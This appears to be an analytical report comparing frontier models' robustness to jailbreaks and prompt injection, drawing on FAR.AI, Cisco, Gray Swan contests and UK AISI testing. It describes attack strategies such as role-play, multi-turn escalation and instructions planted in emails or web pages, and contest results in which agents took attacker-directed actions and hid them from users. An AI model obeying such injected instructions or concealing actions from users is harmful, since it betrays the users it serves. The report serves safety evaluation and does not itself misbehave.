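Even if 1,000 random attacks produce no universal jailbreaks, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 combinations, at 95% confidence. In a space of more than 100 million combinations, that rate would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks. The expert's 500 attacks also produced none, which is stronger evidence of robustness because the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Grok and Gemini.

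Others had already found jailbreaks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) dates from June, weeks before FAR.AI tested the model, and AI Frontiers has described a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol for cyberattacks. Anthropic may have patched the Fable 5 jailbreak before FAR.AI's test, or FAR.AI may not have tried that kind of attack.

Excluding adaptive attacks probably favors the highest-ranked models most. Timm and colleagues left them out because each one needs its own search against a live model, which would be impractical across so many attacks and requests. They also note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Static attacks were already enough to break Grok and Gemini, but the test doesn't show whether Claude and GPT would keep their lead against adaptive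 ones.

The results also depend on the accuracy of the judge, which, compared with human labels, wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The misses matter more because the threshold was 75%. If they were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and only just qualify. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, the same attack would score about 67% and usually fail. The misses can't have been quite that even, because attacks on Grok and Gemini reached the threshold in explosives, where the judge missed 27%. Still, the four-way tie in biology may be partly due to the judge being too strict there.

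Nobody knows how often the judge misses real successes against Claude or GPT. The human labellers read 200 replies from earlier versions of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review found no real jailbreaks, so the judge had no successes to miss. Timm and colleagues argue that errors don't affect the comparison between models because the judge's error rates are similar across them, but for missed successes their evidence comes only from Gemini and Grok 4.3. The review could only improve the judge's figures, because the labellers rechecked the 84 cases where they had disagreed with the judge but not the cases where they had agreed.

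The judge also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which would make a successful attack less dangerous. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, and they doubt it could change the ranking when the gaps are so large.

FAR.AI does red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find weaknesses, for leading AI companies. Timm and colleagues don't state whether any of the four developers FAR.AI ranks is a client. They sent the developers an unredacted version of the report before publication and invited factual corrections. The published method makes bias in the scoring easier to detect, but readers could better judge the choice of attacks if they knew who had paid FAR.AI for similar work.

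FAR.AI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from another developer, Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under a single short attack that needs no changes between requests. A buyer who saw only the first figure would rank Kimi with the safest models. The second figure can't be compared with the leaderboard's counts, because it is the success rate of one attack, while the leaderboard counts how many attacks reached a threshold.

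### Fifteen models under single messages and longer conversations

In May 2026, Cisco published results for 15 commercial models, most of them a generation older than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard. It ran two tests on each model. The single-turn test used 2,006 prompts, each sent as one message. The multi-turn test used adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out, each spread over a conversation. Cisco ran 6,986 of these attacks, about 466 per model. The first column below shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded, and the second shows the percentage of multi-turn attacks that succeeded.

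| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |

The single-turn test suggests that Google is much more trustworthy than Amazon, but the multi-turn test suggests the opposite. Single-message attacks succeeded less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against any of the three Nova models, while attacks spread over a conversation succeeded far more often against it. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had nearly the same single-turn results but were at opposite ends of the multi-turn ranking.

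Cisco also sorts the prompts in its single-turn and multi-turn tests into different categories of harm. Attacks succeeded most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice in the single-turn test, and on murder in the multi-turn test. The difference in subject matter may therefore explain some of the reversal between Amazon and Google. Developers' policies also vary far more on profanity or specialised advice than on nerve agents, so a high single-turn rate may partly reflect what a company chose to permit.

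Switching from one multi-turn strategy to another made much less difference. Cisco's attackers used five main strategies, such as role-play or gradual escalation, and the average success rates ranged only from 20% to 30%. Within each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79.5 percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning did badly against all five, so its poor score isn't due to any single strategy.

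Some of the largest differences are within a single company's lineup. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time against the flagship GPT-5.4, twice the 12.2% rate for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, with no other change to the model or test, cut the multi-turn rate by 44.83 points, which is more than the gap between Grok with reasoning on and Claude Opus 4.5. Attributing that gap between companies to safety culture would therefore require further evidence.

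*AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports on a joint study by Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford that undermines the assumption that better reasoning makes a model safer. Together with the results for Grok, this suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the attack, so a ranking made with reasoning enabled may not hold against attacks that exploit it.

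Small gaps in Cisco's table mean little. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models, but its 3.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is within sampling error for about 466 attacks per model. The true uncertainty is larger because Cisco ran nearly five attacks per conversation on average, and attacks within a conversation are unlikely to be independent. Cisco also took its success labels from an earlier stage of its testing without rechecking them, and it gives no error rates for the judging. It says the results reflect the behaviour of base models, not finished products with their own system prompts and filters.

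Cisco has a commercial reason to stress how vulnerable these models are, but no obvious reason to favour a particular developer. There is therefore more reason to doubt the overall level of the attack success rates than the ranking of the models.

### The same scenarios in two languages

Language can change a ranking even when the attacks stay the same. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate 363 scenarios, written in English by experienced testers, into Mexican Spanish. They gave each scenario, both as text alone and as text with an image, to four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Mistral's Pixtral Large and Alibaba's Qwen Omni. Nine English speakers and nine Spanish speakers rated the replies in their own language, without knowing which model had written them. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack,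 a much lower bar than FAR.AI's.

| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |

Claude and GPT-5 were more robust than Pixtral and Qwen in both English and Spanish. Pixtral was clearly the most vulnerable model in English, but Qwen was more vulnerable in Spanish. Claude was more robust than GPT-5 only in English.

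A difference between the two groups of raters could account for part of this, since no one rated replies in both languages. Ford and colleagues argue that more lenient Spanish-speaking raters would have lowered every model's score, but Qwen's rose. They also found that verbal tactics such as role-play worked less well in Spanish, while attacks that used a harmful image worked better. They attribute this to safety training that relied mainly on English feedback, which they say makes the models respond differently to persuasion in other languages. The study doesn't establish this, because the researchers had no access to the training. They acknowledge that translation may also have weakened prompts that rely on tone.

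The study also shows that success rates depend heavily on the individual prompt. In the researchers' statistical model of the harm ratings, scenarios had a standard deviation of 1.80 on the log-odds scale, so a scenario one standard deviation more provocative than average had about six times the odds of a more harmful rating. The odds ratios that Ford and colleagues report for the four models imply a standard deviation of about 1.0 on the same scale, so the variance between scenarios was roughly three times the variance between models.

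This is a strong reason not to compare success rates from different tests, since a harder set of prompts could easily outweigh the difference between two developers. It is a weaker objection to tests that give every model the same prompts. A prompt that is hard for all four models to resist raises all their scores without changing their order. The order changes only when a prompt is unusually effective against only some of the models, as role-play in English seems to have been against Pixtral.

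### Rankings from other security companies

Two more companies that sell security services publish running comparisons, and their results differ from FAR.AI's and from each other's. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* ranks the five most jailbroken model families of the previous six months as Grok, Google's Flash, Anthropic's Haiku, Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT. The first two places fit FAR.AI's results. Haiku is third on that list, but Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 98.32 in May 2026 on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where a higher score means better security.

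OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 65.35 when it later entered F5's leaderboard, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak against it in 1,500 attacks. On a more recent version of the leaderboard, F5 Labs ranks Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. Grok 4.7 is newer than the version FAR.AI tested, so it may simply be better protected.

The drop in F5 Labs' scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models is harder to attribute to the developer. Between two updates in 2026, the 397B version fell from 92.37 to 77.58, and two others fell by 11 and 18 points. The 397B model is open-weight, so anyone can download a copy that doesn't change. Unless F5 Labs accessed it through a service that had changed between the updates, the most likely cause of its lower score is a change in the test rather than carelessness by Alibaba.

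### Which orderings survive a change of attacks

The most consistent result is that models from Anthropic and OpenAI resist attack better than those from Google and SpaceXAI (called xAI when Cisco tested its models). This holds for random and expert attacks in FAR.AI's test, and for single messages and conversations in Cisco's. In Cisco's multi-turn test, attacks succeeded at most 24.7% of the time against any Claude or GPT model, and at least 43.5% of the time against any Gemini or Grok model. Part of the pattern recurs with newer models and different attacks in Gray Swan's chemical misuse test, where a single attempt was about four times as likely to break Google's Gemini 4 Neon as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The clearest exception is the low score F5 gives GPT-5.5, which deserves some weight, but less because F5's scores are unsteady.

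It is much harder to say which of the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, is ahead. Both scored zero in FAR.AI's test. Claude did better than the flagship GPT models in Cisco's multi-turn test, but the smaller GPT-5.4 models did about as well as Claude. Ford and colleagues found that Claude was ahead in English but not in Spanish, and 0DIN ranks two Claude families as more jailbroken than GPT.

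Whether Google or SpaceXAI ranks higher depends on the settings. In FAR.AI's test, Grok was the weaker of the two by both the number of jailbreaks and their cost. In Cisco's multi-turn test, Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off did worse than Gemini 3 Pro, but with reasoning on it did much better.

Attack choice is therefore enough to explain many of the gaps in a league table, including the one between Amazon and Google. It is a poor explanation for the gap between the top two and bottom two companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because random combinations, an expert's selection and Cisco's conversations would all have to suit the weaknesses of the same two companies' models by chance.

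## Public red-teaming competitions

FAR.AI and Cisco chose their own attacks. In a public red-teaming competition, anyone can sign up and attack the models however they like, and the organiser pays for successful attacks. The results don't depend on one tester's choice of attacks, but they do depend on what attackers expect to win prizes for.

The largest competitions take place on the Gray Swan Arena, an online platform whose owner, Gray Swan, sells AI security testing and monitoring.

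### How a competition works

The organiser first lists behaviours, which are specific things the model must not do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medicine sales agent that must not charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. Attackers had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. Participants choose a behaviour and a model, see the reply at once, and try again. They know each model only by a code name, so they can't easily target a particular developer.

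An automated judge assesses each claimed success. In the 2025 contest, participants could appeal its decisions to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Attackers have a reason to appeal only when the judge misses a success, so appeals probably raised every model's attack success rate a little.

Most of these contests test agents, which are models that use tools to act for someone. Attackers either talk to the agent directly or plant a prompt injection in something it reads. Some of the behaviours they try to elicit are ordinary jailbreak goals, such as writing malicious code. Many others break a rule set by the business that deployed the agent and would be harmless elsewhere. For example, marking an email as read is a security failure if a stranger's message made the agent do it and the user misses a deadline. A developer could build a very good classifier for biological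 weapons and gain nothing in such a contest. Developers also have a commercial reason to do well, because prompt injection harms their own customers.

Fixed attacks soon stop distinguishing between models, which is one reason to recruit human attackers. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection describes planting the same kind of injected message in 949 test episodes for each of 11 models. Five obeyed it less than 1% of the time. Reflection cautions that the test measures resistance to a single static attack.

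### The 2025 agent challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI held the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the largest contest Gray Swan had run up to then. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models across 44 behaviours. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) published these figures, with the ASR as a share of attempts:

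| Model | Attempts | Successes | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98,403 | 1,819 | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92,425 | 2,259 | 2.44% |
| OpenAI o3 | 13,958 | 349 | 2.50% |
| OpenAI o1 | 80,895 | 2,073 | 2.56% |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
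| Cohere Command R | 103,121 | 3,833 | 3.72% |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, high reasoning | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 65,599 | 4,084 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |
| Seven unnamed models (range) | 35,350–105,618 | 1,640–3,468 | 2.99–4.64% |

Anthropic's models took four of the first five places. OpenAI's models were spread more widely across the ranking, and its weakest had about twice the attack success rate of its strongest. Gray Swan withheld the names of seven models at the developers' request. Google and Amazon both had models in the contest, but neither company is named in these results, so they can't be used to compare two of the largest developers with the others.

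### A few percent or nearly all

Across all 22 models, about 3.5% of attempts succeeded. Zou and colleagues also report success rates near 100%, but those come from a benchmark they built afterwards from the contest's successful attacks. They filtered these attacks with a stricter judge, kept up to five for each pairing of model and behaviour, and ran the resulting 4,700 on 19 models. The models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all behaviours with ten.

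Unlike the contest results, the benchmark left out failed attempts, which made up more than 96% of all attempts in the contest. It also measured the share of behaviours broken at least once, which grows with repeated attempts.

This design makes a rate near 100% almost inevitable. The benchmark holds about 107 attacks per behaviour, so 100 tries use most of them, including attacks that had already worked on the same model. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini are more informative, because neither model was in the contest and the attacks still worked well on them.

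Anthropic stopped reporting the benchmark in 2026 because Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. Those scores may partly reflect familiarity with the attacks, since Gray Swan gave the developers who sponsored the contest its full attack data so they could test new models against it.

### Thirteen models under indirect prompt injection

In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest on attacks planted in emails, web pages, code and other material that AI agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

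Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 1.3%, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 4.8%. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13 of them.

To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take the harmful action and keep its final answer from revealing this to the user. The second condition widened the gap between the top and bottom models. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those cases. Opus hid it in only about a quarter of its cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore took the harmful action about eight times as often as Opus, but its published attack success rate is 17 times as high. The apparent difference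 between the two developers roughly doubles because the scoring gives credit to an agent that obeys an attacker and then admits it, which is a judgement about what users need.

The ranking partly matches the controlled jailbreak tests. Claude and GPT models again did well, and Google's did badly. But xAI's Grok 4 was in the top group with Claude and GPT, although later and earlier Grok models were among the easiest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's and Cisco's tests. The comparison is imperfect because the model versions differ, but it suggests that resistance to prompt injection may not be a reliable proxy for resistance to jailbreaks.

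The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the contest. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that the models "differed sharply" and that the differences didn't follow capability uniformly. It suggests that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of the models they adopt, which is a more modest use than judging a developer's priorities. CAISI's account isn't an independent check on the data, because its staff co-wrote the paper on the contest.

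### Contests with newer models

Gray Swan repeated the injection contest in the first quarter of 2026 and again in April, June, July and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Anthropic took 1,130 attacks from the first-quarter contest and ran them on newer models. These are the chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
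| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic, whose models scored best, ran this comparison itself and says it selected attacks that transferred well between models. This selection leaves out attacks that work on only one model family, so a model with unusual weaknesses would look stronger than it is. However, Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may have had them, which if anything helped the competitors. It also warned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro's result directly with the others, because participants had developed attacks on that model during the contest.

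In November 2026, Reflection described another three-week contest that it is sponsoring with other developers. Participants attack production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and its tools in a finished product. This should bring the results closer to what customers face.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

The contests are good evidence that robustness doesn't simply come with intelligence. If it did, a ranking of developers by attack success rate (ASR) would mostly repeat the ranking by capability and would be little evidence of effort. Davies plotted contest results against scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found an R-squared of 0.097, which means that differences in GPQA score account for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. For the injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA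 score and ASR, which gives almost the same R-squared. The two results may not be independent, because Davies doesn't say which Gray Swan contest the first figure comes from.

Neither larger size nor more reasoning consistently made models harder to attack. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attacks on it succeeded slightly more often. With more reasoning, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet but more often against o3-mini.

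Dziemian and colleagues also point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA but had ASRs of 8.5% and 4.8%. The overall rates cover different tasks, which weakens the example. Gemini's rate was 16.2% in the scenarios where an agent operates a graphical interface, and Kimi wasn't tested on those because it can't process images. On tool use alone, Gemini's rate was 8.9%, so it probably was the less robust model.

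The weak correlation comes from only 13 models, so by the usual approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29 with 95% confidence. Capability might therefore explain as much as half of the variation or none of it. All the models were also near the frontier, and a correlation that is clear across a wide range of capability can disappear among models of similar capability. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

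Pooling results across developers may hide a trend within each company. Among the Claude models in the injection contest, the more capable ones were consistently more robust, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was more capable and more robust than its Nova 1 Premier. Greater capability may improve robustness when a developer also trains for it, even if capability alone does little.

The results rule out a very tight link between capability and robustness, so models don't automatically become secure as they improve. But the results don't show that investment explains the remaining 90% of the variation, which also reflects chance, the choice of behaviours, model age and other differences between the companies. Davies attributes progress to targeted investment based on other evidence, mainly UK AISI's own expert testing and its work with developers.

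### Attacks that work on several models

Participants often reuse an attack that has worked on one model against another. To measure how often this succeeds, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from the injection contest and ran them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time and never on Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in the 2025 challenge. They also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

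Attacks that work on the most robust models usually work on less robust ones too, and transfer in the other direction is less common. This asymmetry supports the idea that robustness is a general property of a model. If each model had its own unrelated weaknesses, attacks would transfer equally badly in both directions.

The exact transfer rates need more caution because they depend partly on which models the attacks came from. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen. But only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had first succeeded against Opus, while 344 had first succeeded against Gemini, and the researchers counted each model's own attacks in its total. An attack is more likely to work on the model where someone found it. At least half of the 44 Opus attacks worked on Opus again, accounting for about a third of the successes against it. A collection with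 equal numbers from each model would have made Opus look less secure, though still far more secure than Gemini, since Gemini's own attacks make up only 13% of the collection.

Sixteen percent of the attacks succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. This is a large improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one reason not to assume that the older model's score holds for Google's models in general.

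### How the rules affect the ranking

Prizes influence how long attackers spend on each target. In the 2025 challenge, a large part of the $171,800 prize pool went to the participants with the most unique breaks, so repeating a success earned less than finding a new one. The top five each had 924 unique breaks, which is 22 models times 42 behaviours. They had probably broken nearly every available target, and Gray Swan used speed to break the tie.

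Suppose that every attacker stops at the first success and moves on. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, they need 1/p attempts on average, so the contest's ASR over n behaviours will be close to

n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

If attackers keep trying each behaviour until they succeed, the contest's attack success rate (ASR) is the harmonic mean of the rates for each behaviour, which the hardest behaviours dominate. A model that fails 10% of the time on one behaviour and 1% on another would have an ASR of 5.5% in a test with equal numbers of attempts on each. In the contest, attackers would need about 110 attempts for two successes, an ASR of 1.8%. A second model that fails 4% of the time on both would have an ASR of 4% either way, so it would look more robust than the first model in the test but less robust in the contest. Real attackers also give up on hard targets, which raises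 the ASR, but a contest can still make a developer with uneven protection look better than the test would.

Differences in how often each model was attacked matter less for the attack success rate per attempt. In the injection contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 12,000. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so more attempts would not have changed the rate much. They would have changed the number of scenarios broken at least once, and Opus's count of 13 out of 37 might well be higher if attackers had tried it as often as Gemini. Most models faced 130 to 160 different people, and Gray Swan shuffled the code names for each participant, so preferences for particular names or list positions should average out.

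Attackers also improve during a contest, which puts models added late at a disadvantage. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 challenge near its end, and Zou and colleagues think its attack success rate may be too high as a result. GPT-5.1 entered the injection contest halfway through. If practice made a difference, it hurt OpenAI's results in both cases. Reuse of attacks probably hurt Anthropic's results, because it had several related models in each contest, which gave attackers more chances to practise on them. Neither effect can explain why these two developers did well.

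Chance affects these results more than the number of attempts suggests. The 50 most active participants in the injection contest produced about 88% of the activity, and four of the five attack templates that worked most widely each came from a single person. If one of those people had not taken part, some models might have scored noticeably better. The gap between 1.0% and 1.3% is therefore too small to interpret, but a few individuals are unlikely to explain a gap between 0.5% and 8.5%.

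How much a perfect record shows about a model's robustness depends on the skill of the people who attacked it. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to inject instructions failed, and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed.

For the injection contest, Gray Swan asked developers to switch off the classifiers and filters that some apply by default. This makes the models themselves easier to compare, but it excludes one of the main protections a developer can spend money on. In Anthropic's later tests, adding detectors that inspect incoming material reduced the success rate of automated injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks from 0.56% to 0.18%. If a developer relies on such protections, the contest results will understate how robust its product is.

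The organisers also disabled reasoning where they could, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the transfer tests, Kimi did slightly better with reasoning than without, so leaving reasoning on probably didn't cause Gemini's poor result.

### Developers as sponsors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the 2025 challenge. Gray Swan's *Latest News* shows that Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined while it was under way. Anthropic proposed the injection contest and commented on its design, and Anthropic's model came first. Google's model came last, and none of the paper's authors are from Google.

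Developers' involvement in the competition creates an apparent conflict of interest, but it didn't reliably lead to good scores. Meta helped develop the scenarios and Amazon collaborated on their design, yet Meta's SecAlign 70B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier were among the more vulnerable models. Anthropic's models also outperformed Google's in tests by FAR.AI and Cisco, which used different attacks.

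Access to the data is a more plausible advantage. After the injection contest, participating developers received the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, while only UK AISI and CAISI received everything. A developer that takes part regularly can train against the methods Gray Swan's community favours, and will probably do better next time than an equally careful developer that stays away. Some of that gain is real protection, because attackers elsewhere use similar methods, but the rest only improves contest scores, and the results don't show how much of the gain is of each kind.

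## Tests by government institutes

At UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, a small team of experts attacks one developer's system for weeks, often with that developer's help. A public contest instead brings in hundreds of outsiders who see little more than a model's replies.

### What the institutes can see

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the biological safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, months before the launches. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers had prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the monitor models that look for misuse. OpenAI also switched off parts of the system so the testers could attack the rest separately, and stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts. UK AISI attacked a prototype,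 OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to the classifiers it was building for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against better-guarded versions. They also saw the classifiers' scores, so unlike outsiders, they could tell whether a failed attack had nearly worked. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak from these tests, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

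All this makes the institutes very good at finding weaknesses, but it also means that a criminal wouldn't need the same amount of time. By the end of the 2025 project, developing a universal attack on OpenAI's full system would set off many moderation flags. OpenAI expects that an ordinary user who did this would eventually lose their account.

CAISI's best-documented work on a finished product concerns agent security. Its team combined two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent with a hijacking attack on the model. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

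Many of CAISI's other tests measure what models can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It also says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can assess their capabilities. Such a test can show how much a model could help an attacker, but not how hard the public version is to jailbreak.

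### Minutes against hours

The institutes' most useful figures for comparing developers are the times that Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, gave in December 2025.

| What UK AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |
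| Biological misuse and other harmful requests, on one model | 10 minutes (other) | 5 hours (biological) | About 30 |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, makes the same three kinds of comparison and supplies some missing details. The times measure how long it took to find a universal jailbreak. For the comparisons between developers and between categories, UK AISI counted a jailbreak only if the forbidden information it extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so its results can distinguish models only by how long each one took to break.

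The models released six months apart seem to show a fortyfold improvement, at least in biology, the subject of both tests. The team used a known public attack on the earlier model but had to invent a new one for the later model, which exaggerates the improvement. The tests were also six months apart, so the team had more practice when it attacked the later model, which has the opposite effect. UK AISI doesn't say whether the same developer made both models. If different developers did, the ratio combines progress over time with a difference between companies.

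The gap between 30 minutes and five hours comes closest to a ranking of developers, because both models were recent and both attacks concerned biological misuse. But UK AISI attributes such gaps partly to how much effort each company puts into its safeguards and partly to which of its systems get the most advanced ones. The developer of the model jailbroken in 30 minutes may therefore protect another of its products much better.

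Offering a model only as a closed service does not guarantee strong resistance to jailbreaks. UK AISI broke open-weight models far faster than well-defended closed models, but closed models from developers with weaker defences took about as little time to break as open-weight ones.

These figures are a year old. The AI Security Institute lists its red team's publications up to 23 November 2026, and none of the titles refers to a newer comparison of jailbreak times.

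### One model, two results

The contrast between five hours in one test and ten minutes in another is the most informative of the three because both tests used the same model. The company, its leadership and habits, the model's age and capability, and the institute attacking it were all the same, so none of them can explain the thirtyfold difference.

The most obvious remaining explanation, which Davies gives, is that companies invest in protecting a subset of requests. But some subjects are also easier to guard than others. UK AISI points out that a developer can more easily block a category with few legitimate uses, since doing so inconveniences fewer customers. Many questions about software vulnerabilities come from people trying to fix them, so a filter as strict as the one for pathogens would drive these users away. A developer could therefore spend the same amount on both subjects and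 still get less protection in one of them.

The testers' knowledge may have contributed too. Davies doesn't say which requests the team tried first, or whether the team already had an attack that worked on the less protected subjects. If it did, ten minutes is the time it took to try a known attack, as with the older model in the six-month comparison.

Whatever the causes, the ratio between subjects on one model is about three times the ratio between developers on one subject. If developer A's model takes five hours to break for biology and ten minutes for fraud, while developer B's takes 30 minutes for either, A looks ten times as robust as B on a biology test, but B looks three times as robust as A on a fraud test. Each company has only one safety culture, so at least one of these rankings must be a misleading measure of it.

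UK AISI found that protection was uneven within a category of misuse, so even "biology" may be too broad a label. It also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

### Expert hours as a unit of measurement

Davies calls time a rough metric, and a simple model shows how rough. Suppose that an attacker has the same chance of success in every minute of work, however long they have already tried. If two models are equally robust and the attacker breaks each of them once, the chance that the first takes at least r times as long as the second is 1/(1 + r). The second is just as likely to be the slow one, so the chance of a gap that large in either direction is

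2 / (1 + r)

On these assumptions, luck alone would produce a tenfold gap, like the one between developers, in 18% of comparisons between equally robust models. It would produce a thirtyfold gap about 6% of the time and a 42-fold gap a little under 5% of the time.

Real searches are probably less erratic, because experts try the methods they trust first and learn from each failure. But UK AISI chose the published pairs to illustrate how much robustness varies, which favors pairs with large differences. The general claim that some systems are much harder to break than others is far better supported than any of the ratios, because it rests on two years of testing.

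According to Davies, the team has responded to every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send a model thousands of questions and prompts until its safeguards failed. When a program does most of the searching, an attack may take fewer hours of expert work and cost more in computing, even if the target is as robust as before.

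Experience with a particular developer also helps testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the private firms it hires already know its policies and safeguards from many earlier launches when they test a new model. UK AISI has presumably gained the same advantage by working repeatedly with OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, it may break their models sooner than it would break an equally robust model from a developer it had never tested.

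UK AISI withholds details of its methods for high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore can't adjust for how many people worked on each model, or for whether the reported hours include time spent reading the developer's documents. The institute discloses that it sometimes tested systems before release or with safeguards that differed from the public version's, so a difference in hours between models could partly reflect the access it had to each.

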